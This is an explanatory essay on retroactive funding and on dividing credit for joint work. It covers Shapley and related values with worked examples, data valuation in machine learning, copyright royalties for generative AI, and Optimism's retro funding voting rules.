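# Paying for contributions after their results are known: Shapley credit, retroactive funding, impact certificates and prizes

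## Why pay afterwards, and what has to be decided

Retroactive funding is payment for work after its results are known. With a grant, the funder pays beforehand, based on a plan and a judgment of how likely it is to succeed. Economists call grants and other subsidies for research inputs "push mechanisms", and prizes and other rewards for research outputs "pull mechanisms" (Rietzke 2015, *Push or Pull?*). Governments mostly use push mechanisms. The United States government, for example, spent over $64 billion on research grants in 2016 and less than $0.1 billion on prizes (Price 2018, *Grants*).

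Patents also reward success after the fact, but they only help people who can charge for what they have made. A free software library or a public dataset may earn its maker nothing, however useful it proves. In 2021 Optimism, a company that builds on the Ethereum blockchain, and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, proposed that a "retro funder", a person or organization with money, promise to reward whatever turns out to have been valuable. Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* compares this to the sale of a startup. Investors put money into unproven companies because somebody may later buy them at a high price. Nobody buys a free library, so the retro funder acts as the buyer.

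### Judging before and judging after

The usual argument for waiting is that "it's easier to agree on what was useful in the past" than on what might be useful later, as Optimism's *How Retro Funding Works* puts it. Prediction is hard. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested it using pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers. For each of 45 pairs, five specialists judged which idea had done better on the papers' own tests, spending about nine minutes on each judgment. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. With so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from the mid-thirties to the low sixties, and the researchers describe the pairs as a challenging subset, so the result doesn't show that experts can't predict research outcomes.

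In the same study, the researchers trained a language model on 6,000 past comparisons, and it picked the winner in 64.4% of the 45 pairs and in 77% of a full test set of 1,585. If software can forecast results, there is less reason to wait for them before paying. But the model was choosing between two methods with a known test, and most funders have no such test when they read a proposal. Models do worse on less well-defined questions. *rTaste* (2026), reviewing work on how well people and machines judge research ideas, reports that automated judges reproduce experts' preferences only partially or barely better than chance, and that language models strongly tend to approve whatever proposal they read.

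*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviewers' scores for research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. Each of 43 researchers spent about a hundred hours carrying out one assigned idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had written 24. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. The model's ideas scored 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness as proposals but 4.1 once carried out, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. For most measures, an idea's score before the work was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. The sample is small and every idea concerned ways of prompting language models, but the design comes close to the comparison that matters here, since it holds the idea fixed and changes only what the reviewers can see.

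Reviewers often disagree, which must explain some of that weak correlation. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They report the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that gives roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances. It averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, below the conventional threshold of 0.75 for "good" reliability. They also cite earlier studies that found values between 0.17 and 0.37 for single reviewers.

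Experts ought to judge research much better than this in hindsight, but there is less evidence that they do than supporters suggest. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013), in *The Assessment of Science*, examined expert ratings of published papers. Two experts working independently gave the same score to 47% of 716 biomedical papers, compared with the 40% expected by chance. Their scores had a correlation of 0.36, about the same as the best results for single reviewers of proposals. The ratings also tracked the journal's prestige more closely than they tracked later citations.

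Published papers have already passed one filter, which leaves less variation for experts to agree about. More importantly, these experts had a finished paper but little record of what other people had gone on to do with it. Hindsight helps when a judge can point to an observed result of the finished work, such as the method beating its rivals or hospitals now running the software. A retroactive funder that pays on publication day gains very little from hindsight. Even Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding*, an enthusiastic survey of the method, calls the principle "a relative claim, not an absolute one".

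### Who bears the risk

A funder that gives a grant loses its money if the project fails. Promising to pay later instead shifts that risk to the worker, who loses the time and money spent on a failed project. A backer can take on this risk by paying the worker's costs up front in return for a share of any later payment.

Ouellette (2014), in *Innovation Law Beyond IP*, gives the simplest version of the arithmetic, from work with Daniel Hemel. A project needs $1 more than its researcher can expect to earn from it, and it has a one-in-ten chance of success. The funder can hand over $1 now or promise $10 on success. The expected cost is the same, and a researcher who is indifferent to risk should not prefer either. If the funder backs ten such projects, it gets one success on average. Grants cost it $10 for certain. Promises also cost it $10 on average, but there is about a one-in-three chance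 that all ten projects fail and it pays nothing. The failed projects cost just as much as before, but whoever put up the $1 for each one bears that cost instead of the funder.

Real researchers are rarely indifferent. Ouellette points out that later rewards are uncertain as well as delayed, and that people may respond more to $1 today than to a 10% chance of $10. Owocki describes a builder who works on critical infrastructure for six months and only then applies for payment. A well-funded team can manage that, but a freelancer often can't. So a retroactive funder will usually have to offer more than $10 for the same work, because the payment has to cover the risk and the wait as well as the work.

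In exchange, the funder gets more influence over how hard researchers work. The standard reasoning, which Rietzke sets out, is that a grant may pay the researcher regardless of what she produces, so she has little reason to put in effort the funder cannot observe. A reward for output gives her that reason. Price thinks critics overstate the problem with grants, because researchers who live on them need the next one and so have a reason to work hard on the current one. He adds that failed projects still produce trained people and knowledge of what does not work. His evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health, where the same scientists apply repeatedly. The prospect of another grant would not motivate someone who expects to apply only once.

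### Dividing the credit

Suppose we wait until a result is known, and everyone agrees it is worth $12,000. Two people made it, and neither could have produced any of it without the other. We still have to decide how much each contributed.

The natural way to measure a person's contribution is to compare what happened with what would have happened if that person had not taken part, which is called the counterfactual. The difference in value is the person's counterfactual value. If two people are both necessary to produce something worth 12, removing either one loses the full 12, so each has a counterfactual value of 12. A funder that paid each person that amount would spend 24 on something worth 12. With three necessary people, it would spend 36.

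Charities meet this problem in practice. The blog post *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* imagines a donor, Victoria, who hears about effective giving from one organisation, picks her charities on the advice of another, and gives $1 million. If any of the three had been absent, the gift would not have reached those charities, so each can truthfully claim $1 million. The post argues that this is not a paradox, because each claim measures what would be lost without one party, and the error is to add the claims together. The undivided figure is the right one for someone deciding whether to act. In an example from the discussion under the post, an action costing $2 would enable a project to produce $1 billion of benefit, but so many others have contributed that the actor's share of the credit is a billionth, or $1. An actor who compared that $1 with the $2 cost would not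 act, and the $1 billion of benefit would be lost.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) replies with a case in which undivided figures lead people astray. Two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund one project that yields 15, or each fund a separate project that yields 10. Each donor's counterfactual value in the joint project is 15, so donors who maximize that figure end up producing 15 in total instead of 20. Defenders of the undivided figure answer that the donors should talk to each other, since switching together gains 5. That works for two donors but would be much harder for two thousand.

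A payer's budget has to add up, which partly settles the matter. Shares have full payout when they sum to exactly the value created. Undivided counterfactual values do not have this property, and can sum to too much or too little. Sempere mentions Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus. If either had not, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual value of zero. Full payout does not resolve the $2 case, though, because someone who will receive $1 for an action that costs $2 still has a good reason not to take it. One commenter under the post suggests subtracting everybody's costs before dividing the benefit, which helps only if the payer knows the costs.

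### One tool, two applications

In a slightly larger example, A is a software tool, and B and C are two applications that other people have built on it. Either application does the whole job, so having both adds nothing. A with B, A with C, and all three together are each worth 12. Every other group is worth 0, including A alone and the two applications without the tool. A's maker is an upstream contributor, someone whose earlier work a later result relied on.

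One way to divide the 12 is by each contributor's leave-one-out value, which is the value lost when only that contributor is removed.

| Removed | Still there | Value left | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 0 | 12 |
| B | A and C | 12 | 0 |
| C | A and B | 12 | 0 |

The three values happen to add up to 12, so the payer has no complaint, but B and C do. The tool is worth nothing without an application, yet they get nothing for building the applications. Each scores zero only because the other exists. Before C came along, B's leave-one-out value was 12, and C's arrival reduced it to 0 without adding any value. If both builders see this coming, neither has a reason to start, and A is left with a tool worth 0.

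A duplicate adds nothing, and a funder may not want to encourage more of them. That is a reason to pay one application builder nothing, but leave-one-out pays nothing to both. It treats every contributor as the last to arrive, although a contributor's marginal contribution (the amount by which a group's value rises when that contributor joins) depends on who is already there. B adds 12 on joining A, but 0 on joining A and C. The pattern is common outside software. Sempere describes a job worth 100 with seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle, where the organisation's counterfactual value is 100 and each applicant's is 0.

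### What every scheme has to settle

Splitting the money is one decision among several. Anyone who sets up a scheme for paying afterwards has to answer these questions, or let the answers emerge by accident:

- What counts as the result? For A it might be the release of the tool, the number of people who use it, or the good that those people do with it. The release is the easiest to check and tells the payer least.
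- Who judges the result, and on whose evidence?
- How does the payment divide among A, B and C, and how far upstream does it go? A's maker relied on earlier work too.
- What do the contributors live on until the money arrives?
- What happens if the result is bad? A retro funder can decline to pay for a harmful project, but it generally has no way to send the people responsible a bill.

None of these questions has a settled answer, even where people have the most practice. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, describes the timing of payments, the choice of whose preferences count and the measurement of outcomes as open problems after six years of experiments and more than $150 million in payments.

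Gaming and self-certification can both spoil the answers. Gaming means raising one's payment without raising the value of one's contribution, as when a plumber paid by the hour spends four hours on a two-hour repair. Self-certification means that the person who stands to be paid supplies or vouches for the evidence of the result, or chooses or pays someone else to do so. An example is a builder who hires the inspector whose report decides whether he gets his final instalment. Either problem can occur without the other, since the builder may have done excellent work and the plumber may have certified nothing, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

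There are four competing approaches to these questions. The first is to compute each share by a formula, most often the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's marginal contribution over every order in which the contributors could have joined. The second is to let people decide in hindsight, as when members of Optimism's Citizens' House allocate money to projects they think have helped. The third is to have contributors sell impact certificates, which are tradable claims on the credit for their work or on any later payment for it, and let buyers set the price. The fourth is to fix the target and the reward before the work starts, either through an inducement prize for whoever meets the target or through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist.

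## Computing each contributor's share by formula

The best argument for using a formula is that people who can't agree on how to split a payment may still agree on the conditions a fair split must meet. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley set out a few modest conditions for dividing the gains from joint work and proved that exactly one rule meets them all. Economists call each contributor's share under that rule the Shapley value.

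The rule needs a value function, which gives the value that each possible group of contributors would have produced without the others. In the example of the software tool A and the two applications B and C, the value is 12 for any group that includes A and at least one application, and 0 for any other group. The conditions, or axioms, are:

- Full payout: the shares add up to the value that everyone produced together.
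- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Nothing for nothing: a contributor who adds no value to any group gets no share.
- Additivity: if a result has two separate parts, such as the good a tool did this year and the good it did last year, a contributor's share of the whole is the sum of their shares of the parts.

Several obvious rules for dividing credit fail. An equal split pays people who contributed nothing. Leave-one-out values often don't add up to the value of the result, as with the two people who could each claim 12, or 24 in total, for a result worth 12.

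### Three contributors, six orders

A contributor's Shapley value is the rise in total value when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
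| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

If the payment is $12,000, A's maker gets $8,000 and the two application builders get $2,000 each. Under leave-one-out the builders got nothing.

The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is contributor i's share, n is the number of contributors, v is the value function, and the sum runs over every group S without i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is i's marginal contribution on joining S. When A joins B and C, the fraction is 2! × 0! / 3!, or one third, because A comes last in two of the six orders.

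We can also derive these shares directly from the conditions, which shows why no other rule satisfies them. We split the example into three simpler payments: 12 that requires both A and B, 12 that requires both A and C, and a deduction of 12 that applies only when all three are present. For every group, these add up to the original value. C adds nothing to the payment that requires A and B, so C gets none of it. A and B are interchangeable in that payment, so they get equal shares, and since it must be paid out in full, each gets 6. By the same reasoning, A and C get 6 each from the second payment, and each of the three bears 4 of the deduction. Additivity lets us sum these amounts, which gives 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 for A and 6 − 4 = 2 each for B and C. We can split any value function into pieces like these, so the argument works for any number of contributors.

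Additivity is the easiest condition to dispute. Without it other rules become possible, and *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Heymann and colleagues, 2025) mentions one called the least core. It is based on the idea that no group should receive less than it could have produced by itself. A and B could have produced the full 12 without C, so C must get nothing. B must also get nothing, because A and C could have produced 12 without B. A then takes all 12, as under leave-one-out. That makes sense as a prediction of how people would bargain if they were free to walk away, but it is less persuasive for a retroactive payment, since by then they have all done the work.

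### Data Shapley

Most practical work on dividing credit with Shapley values comes from machine learning, where the contributors are pieces of training data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, introduced a method called Data Shapley, and Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, proposed the same use of the formula. Suppose 1,000 patients supply their medical histories to train a model that predicts heart disease. Each patient's record is a player. The value of any group of records is the accuracy that a model trained on only those records achieves on a separate set of patients.

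Additivity makes sense in this setting because developers usually score a model by adding up its results on individual test cases. A record's value for the whole test should therefore be the sum of its values for each case.

Exact calculation is infeasible for all but tiny datasets. It requires training a model on every possible group of records, and each additional record doubles the number of groups. Ten records make 1,024 groups and twenty make about a million. For 1,000 records, the number of groups has 302 digits. There is also no general shortcut. *Local Shapley* (2026) cites a proof that computing even one contributor's share is "#P-hard", meaning it is among the hardest counting problems.

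Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values from a sample of orders, using a procedure they call Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley:

1. Put the training records in a random order.
2. Start with no data and note the score of an untrained model.
3. Add the next record in the order, retrain the model and measure its score again. Credit the change to that record.
4. Keep going until the score is within a chosen tolerance of the score on the full dataset. Then stop retraining and credit every remaining record with zero for this round.
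5. Repeat with new random orders, and average each record's credits until the averages settle.

Step 4, the truncation, saves a lot of computation because an extra record usually makes little difference to a model that already has plenty of data.

The estimates are useful for finding bad data. Ghorbani and Zou found deliberately mislabelled examples sooner by inspecting records from the lowest estimated value upwards than by using leave-one-out values. On two of the three models, leave-one-out did about as well as inspecting at random. They also estimated the value of patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting cancer. For colon cancer, Nottingham's records had a clearly negative value. Age is the best single predictor of that disease, but Nottingham's diagnosed and healthy patients were of similar ages, which probably misled the model.

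Negative values are useful for cleaning a dataset, but they complicate payment. If the payer raises Nottingham's negative share to zero, the shares add up to more than the total, so the payer has to scale down the others.

### What is possible with large models

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) calculates credit during a single training run, because retraining a large language model thousands of times to settle a payment is impractical. At each small step of training, every example in the current batch pushes the model in some direction. The method compares that direction with the one that would most improve the model on validation data. An example gains credit when the two agree and loses credit when they conflict. Because Shapley values are additive, the example's value is the sum of its credits over the whole run.

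The simplest version takes almost no longer than ordinary training, but it treats the examples in each step as if they had no effect on one another. When contributions add up this way, the order of arrival makes no difference, and the Shapley value equals the leave-one-out value. So this version leaves out the overlaps between contributors that were the reason for using the Shapley value. A more elaborate version accounts for some of these overlaps, so that near-identical examples in a batch share credit, and takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

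Wang and colleagues tested both versions on GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. About 16% of the pieces of training text had negative values under the more elaborate version. Removing those pieces let a new model reach the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps, even though the dataset's creators had already filtered it. The method requires someone to choose the validation data before training starts, and the original version works only with a basic training algorithm. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends it to Adam, which developers use more often.

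In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Google researchers Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) score examples without any training runs. They put one example into a language model's prompt and measure how much more likely the model becomes to give the recorded answer to a similar question. Scoring 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies, in which people had marked the better reply, took 9.7 hours on one A100 chip. They estimate that Data Shapley with retraining would have taken at least 2,600 hours.

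On a different dataset, the quick scores had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with a much fuller Shapley estimate. Two halves of that fuller estimate had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so the quick scores had little room to do better. An older shortcut, which judges examples by how similar they are, had a correlation of almost zero. However, even the fuller estimate measures how much an example helps in a prompt, while a data owner would want to be paid for how much it helped in training. Song and colleagues use the scores to find labelling errors. Repairing or removing the suspect examples and retraining raised accuracy by about half a percentage point.

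A payer can also reduce the number of contributors. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes treating each whole data source as one contributor and averaging over 64 random orders, using a stand-in for the real model. This makes retraining practical, but the shares then measure each source's contribution to the stand-in.

Data valuation is still used more often to clean data than to pay contributors. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes it mainly as a way to remove low-value examples and decide what to collect next. Both tasks need only a rough ranking. Payments depend on the values themselves, so an approximation that is good enough for cleaning can still lead to unfair pay.

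### The Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley

The Shapley value is one of the semivalues, which are weighted averages of a contributor's marginal contributions. The other semivalues also satisfy symmetry and additivity and give nothing to a contributor who adds nothing, but their shares need not add up to the total value.

The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every group that a contributor could join. B could join nobody, A, C, or A and C together. B adds 12 to one of those four groups and 0 to the rest, so its Banzhaf value is 3. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every group size, so in a large dataset the few very small groups count for much more than they do under Banzhaf.

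Beta Shapley has two settings that shift the weight towards smaller or larger groups. It is the ordinary Shapley value when both are set to 1. A common choice is 4 and 1, which favours small groups, where one more example tends to make a visible difference.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Shapley | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Banzhaf | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
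| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

A payer with 12 to spend would be 3 short using Banzhaf values and would have 4.8 left over using these Beta Shapley values. Scaling the shares to fit the budget fixes this but breaks additivity.

In return, users get stability. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce a slightly better or worse model each time, which can change Shapley rankings. According to TransferLab's research summary *Data Banzhaf*, Banzhaf rankings are much more stable, and there is a proof that Banzhaf is the most robust of all the semivalues.

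The example also shows a mistake in the 2019 version of Ghorbani and Zou's paper, which leaves out full payout and states that the other three conditions fix everyone's share up to a constant multiple. Banzhaf meets those three conditions but divides the credit 3:1:1, while Shapley divides it 4:1:1. Without full payout, many rules meet the conditions, so the argument that only one is fair fails.

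### When many owners share the credit

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) show in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* that one data owner's share shrinks in proportion to log(I)/I as the total number of owners, I, grows. They keep that owner's dataset fixed and draw the other owners at random from a common population. When the owner joins k others, the effect on the model is roughly proportional to 1/k, because the new data make up a smaller part of a larger pool. The Shapley value averages this effect over all values of k, which gives the log(I)/I rate.

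By their approximation, an owner who would receive $1,000 among 10 owners would receive about $180 among 100 and $26 among 1,000. Under an equal split, the same $1,000 would fall faster, to $100 and then $10. The slower decline applies only to owners whose data differ from the average in a way that matters to the model. The share of an owner with typical data shrinks at least as fast as it would under an equal split.

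The result depends on the strong assumption that performance varies smoothly with the mix of data in the pool. Under that assumption, more data of exactly the same mix adds nothing, which is often untrue of real training. Tamine and colleagues tested the approximation only on simulated data that fit their assumptions, and they acknowledge that it may not cover models with complex training procedures. The result is still a practical warning that when a share is tiny, an error that looks negligible can be larger than the share itself.

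### Sharing revenue from generative AI

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes paying copyright owners by Shapley value whenever a model produces something from their work. The value function gives each group of owners the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on that group's data would generate the same picture or text. An owner's "royalty share" is their Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values counted as zero.

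They tried this with four painters: Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They started with a model trained on other artists' work, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four painters' work. For a picture in one painter's style, that painter generally received the largest share. For prompts that combined styles, the shares reflected the mixture.

A similar experiment used logos from four owners, Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and prompts asking for Coca-Cola and DHL logos. The four shares were nearly equal, which Wang and colleagues consider correct because no owner had a special connection to the output. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the four companies would split the whole royalty even for a logo that owed almost nothing to them. Wang and colleagues concede that full payout, which is meant to tie payments to the value created, loses this meaning once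 they turn the values into ratios.

The developer also needs a share. One proposal is to add the developer as a player without whom every group is worth nothing, which puts the developer in the same position as A. If the owners' contributions are additive, the developer gets exactly half of the total value, because each owner is credited only in the half of the orders where the developer arrives before them.

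The scheme is best suited to a handful of large owners. With more, retraining takes a lot of compute and the smallest shares are mostly noise. It also relies on owners being honest, because copying their own data could raise their share. Owners may also want to know why someone else received more. Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, define an explanation as the smallest set of records that would reverse the two owners' ranking if transferred from one to the other, and prove that finding this set is computationally intractable in general.

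No deployed scheme appears to pay data owners by their Shapley values. The published work consists of proposals and experiments.

### Shapley values in philanthropy

Sempere recommends that donors and charities use Shapley values instead of undivided counterfactual values, and they give sensible answers in his examples. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus instead of none. When seven idle applicants could fill a job worth 100, the organisation gets 87.5 and each applicant gets about 1.8. In his example with two donors, each would get 7.5 from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so donors who maximise their Shapley values choose the separate projects, which produce more in total.

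These are good reasons to use Shapley values for dividing credit, but weaker reasons to use them for deciding what to do. Suppose A and B exist and somebody is thinking of building C. Without C, A and B get 6 each. With C, the shares are 8, 2 and 2, so C's builder receives 2 for adding nothing and A's maker gains 2, all at B's expense. If C costs 1 to build, its builder profits but the group as a whole loses 1. A second application is useful insurance while B might still fail, but the value function would have to include the chance of failure to count that benefit, and a payer who looks only at the final result will leave it out.

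Each contributor's share also depends on who is counted as a contributor, and the formula doesn't specify how far back to look. Victoria's $1 million gift required her and two organisations, so each gets a third of the credit. If she would never have heard of either organisation without a friend, the friend was also necessary, and each of the four gets a quarter.

The most serious difficulty is that the formula needs values for groups that never existed. Three contributors form eight possible groups and ten form 1,024, but a funder has observed only one. A machine-learning researcher can measure a missing value by training a model without somebody's data, but nobody can rerun a vaccination campaign without one of its partners, so somebody has to guess the values for a campaign like that. Errors in those guesses carry over into the shares, even if the calculation itself is exact.

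### The choice of value function

Even when every group's value can be measured, someone has to choose the measure. The axioms determine the shares only after that choice, and they provide no basis for making it.

A dataset's share of the payment can depend on how its value is measured. For example, a forecasting model might be trained on two datasets, X and Y. Every forecast is off by 10 with neither dataset, by 5 with X alone, by 10 with Y alone, and by 0 with both. If value means the reduction in error, X's Shapley value is 7.5 and Y's is 2.5, so Y's owner gets 25% of the payment, or $3,000 of $12,000. Statisticians often use squared error instead. The squared errors are 100, 25, 100 and 0, which lowers Y's share to 12.5%, or $1,500. Both measures rank the models in the same order, so a developer would build the same model using either one.

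Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, raised this problem at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They measured it in a longer paper that year, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, using five prediction tasks. In each test they changed one choice that a reasonable analyst could have made differently and recalculated everybody's share. They varied three choices:

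- whether to train a model on very small groups of examples (up to a tenth of the dataset) or count those groups as worth no more than having no data;
- whether to use squared error or its square root, in the two tasks that predicted a number;
- how costly a false alarm is compared with a missed case, in the three tasks that sorted cases into categories.

The payments were scaled so that the average example earned 1. In a dataset about credit, changing only the treatment of small groups could change the median example's payment by about 5, and some payments by as much as 15. Most examples in all five datasets were sensitive to at least some of the choices. Between 2% and 5% of examples moved into or out of the bottom tenth of the rankings, depending on the task and the choice. A biased analyst could search the defensible options for one that favours a particular group, with little extra effort.

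The treatment of small groups matters because the Shapley value gives all groups of three examples, taken together, as much weight as all groups containing half the dataset. Popular software for data valuation ignores groups of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset. Leave-one-out values avoid this problem because they never use small groups.

Tamine, Heymann and colleagues found that the choice of metric can also change the ranking. They ranked the examples in eight datasets by Shapley value, once using accuracy and once using the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset to −0.47 on a credit dataset, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly reversed ones. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) argue in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* that the structure of the validation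 set, the cases used for testing, also distorts the values, even when the training data and the model stay the same.

Ghorbani and Zou had already called the dependence on the metric "reasonable and desirable" in 2019, since a patient's record may be more useful for predicting whether people develop heart disease than for predicting when. Their argument is convincing when the metrics represent different goals, but it doesn't justify halving the payment to Y's owner because someone chose to square the errors.

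A better answer is to test for the problem before paying anyone. Tamine and colleagues offer a measure of how far the value function can change before the ranking does. By that measure, a payer could trust the ranking with some confidence on the breast cancer data but not on the credit data. Diehl and Wilson suggest having the people affected agree on the value function, or having regulators limit the choices. Publishing the function in advance would also stop an analyst from picking a favourable one later, though it wouldn't make the original choice less arbitrary. The choice is clearest when the result is revenue and the payer knows what each group would have earned, because there is then no reason to square those amounts.

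The payer could also switch to Banzhaf values. On the credit data, this raised the correlation between the two rankings from −0.47 to 0.87, and it helped on six of the other seven datasets. But Banzhaf values don't add up to the payer's budget, so a payer who wants more stable rankings has to give up full payout.

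## Letting people judge the value in hindsight

Outside machine learning, dividing credit by formula usually involves a lot of guesswork. A funder can avoid most of it by asking people who know the field how much each finished project helped, and paying accordingly. These judges can also consider qualities that nobody has quantified, such as whether a tutorial is clear or a library is well maintained.

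### The 2021 proposal

In Optimism and Vitalik Buterin's 2021 proposal, the retroactive funder is a body called the "results oracle". If people trust it to pay, they will start useful work before any reward arrives, and investors will pay others to do it. The proposal doesn't specify how the oracle should decide which projects to reward. Matuschak mentions the simple option of having experts choose the most important ones.

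According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on impact certificates, the oracle can pay a team directly or support the price of a "project token". Suppose a team issues 1,000 tokens and sells 400 of them to early backers at $5 each, which gives it $2,000 to live on. The oracle later decides that the work deserves $12,000, so it offers to buy any token for $12. The backers make a profit of $2,800, and the team's remaining tokens are worth $7,200. Until the oracle decides, the token's price serves as a forecast of the reward.

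Optimism's rounds have paid projects directly. After the first round, Buterin (2021) was still wondering in *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* when an investor specialising in backing work for later rewards would appear. He stressed that the payments were meant "to change the incentives for anyone working on projects in the future", not to finance the winners' next projects.

Favouring needier projects can make unpaid work less risky, but Buterin recommends only a little of it. He imagines a 20-year-old developer choosing between a $100,000 job and unpaid work on free software, which has a 50% chance of earning a retroactive reward and a 30% chance of leading to success some other way. If the judges ignore other success, the developer has a 35% chance of ending up with nothing. If they favour people who haven't succeeded elsewhere, the chance falls to 20%, with the same number of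 rewards. But an investor with small stakes in many projects would hardly notice the difference, and means-testing requires judges to investigate people's finances and gives projects a reason to look poor.

The programme's slogan, "impact = profit", came out of a debate during the first round about what counts as a public good, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024). The slogan means that contributors should get as much value out of Optimism's community as they put in, so judges are meant to award the difference between the value a team created and what it has already earned from it. A team that created $100,000 of value and has earned $70,000 from it is owed $30,000.

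The slogan doesn't include a rule for dividing the value of joint work, such as the 12 that software tool A produces with applications B and C, so the judges have to find a reasonable split themselves.

### Voting on projects

Optimism pays mostly in its own token, OP. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for the first four rounds at over $100 million. The table shows the rounds that changed how people voted. Many of its figures come from LamprosDAO's *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, a compilation by a group active in Optimism's governance.

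| Round | Voters | What they voted on | Projects | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | 24 | Projects, by quadratic voting | 58 paid | $1 million |
| 2 (2023) | 74 | Projects, by mean | 195 paid | 10 million OP |
| 3 (2023) | 145 | Projects, by median with a quorum | 501 paid | 30 million OP |
| 4 (2024) | Over 100 | Metrics | Over 200 paid | 10 million OP |
| 5 (2024) | 111 | Projects in one category, by median | 79 paid | 8 million OP |
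| Season 7 (2025) | Members and guests | Evaluation algorithms | 338 entered | Up to 16 million OP |

In round 1, each voter had a budget of credits. Under quadratic voting, the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes for a project, so three votes take 9 credits and nine votes take 81. The projects then shared the money in proportion to their votes. Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1* records a median award of $14,670. The top project received only three times as much as the 25th. Buterin blamed the formula for these flat results. He suggested squaring each project's vote total, so that a project with three times the votes would get nine times the money.

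He thought the winners were somewhat better than those in a comparable round run by Gitcoin, an organisation that funds Ethereum projects, where the public had donated to both promising and proven projects. But Optimism's voters were a small, skilled group who also had hindsight, so we can't tell from the comparison which advantage mattered.

Even skilled voters lack the knowledge to judge some projects. A voter judging ethereum.cn, a site that publishes technical articles in Chinese, would need to read Chinese, know the Chinese Ethereum community and understand the subject. Almost none of the voters met all three requirements. Recruiting more varied voters might ensure that one to five of them understood each project, but everyone else would still be voting on it. Under the round's rules, leaving a project blank counted as a vote to give it nothing.

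Round 2 asked each voter to name an exact number of tokens for every project, with very little software to help. Optimism then took the mean of the votes. If x(i, p) is the number of tokens voter i gives to project p, and n is the number of voters, the rule is:

M(p) = [ Σᵢ x(i, p) ] / n

share of p = M(p) / Σ M(q), summed over all projects q

Round 3 replaced the mean with the median, the middle vote when they are sorted by size. It counted only voters who had given the project something, and a project needed at least 17 of them to be paid. Leaving out a separate minimum for the size of the award, the rule is:

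m(p) = median of all x(i, p) greater than 0, if at least 17 voters backed p; otherwise m(p) = 0

share of p = m(p) / Σ m(q), summed over all projects q

Suppose five voters each divide 100 tokens among projects X, Y and Z, and the quorum is three votes instead of 17.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
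| Voter 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Share under the mean rule | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| Median of the votes above zero | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Share under the median rule | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Voter 5 gives everything to X. If that voter had agreed with voters 2 and 3, X's share under the mean rule would have been 20%, so one voter, whether enthusiastic or dishonest, adds 16 percentage points. Under the median rule, X gets 20% either way. The quorum is necessary because of cases like Z, which only one person voted for. Without a quorum, Z's median of 40 would earn it 29% of the money.

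One voter praised the median for making collusion harder and for letting people vote only on projects they knew, since a blank no longer counted against a project. But the median didn't remove every reason to vote tactically. Briman and colleagues show that a voter could gain by misreporting under each of the first four rules.

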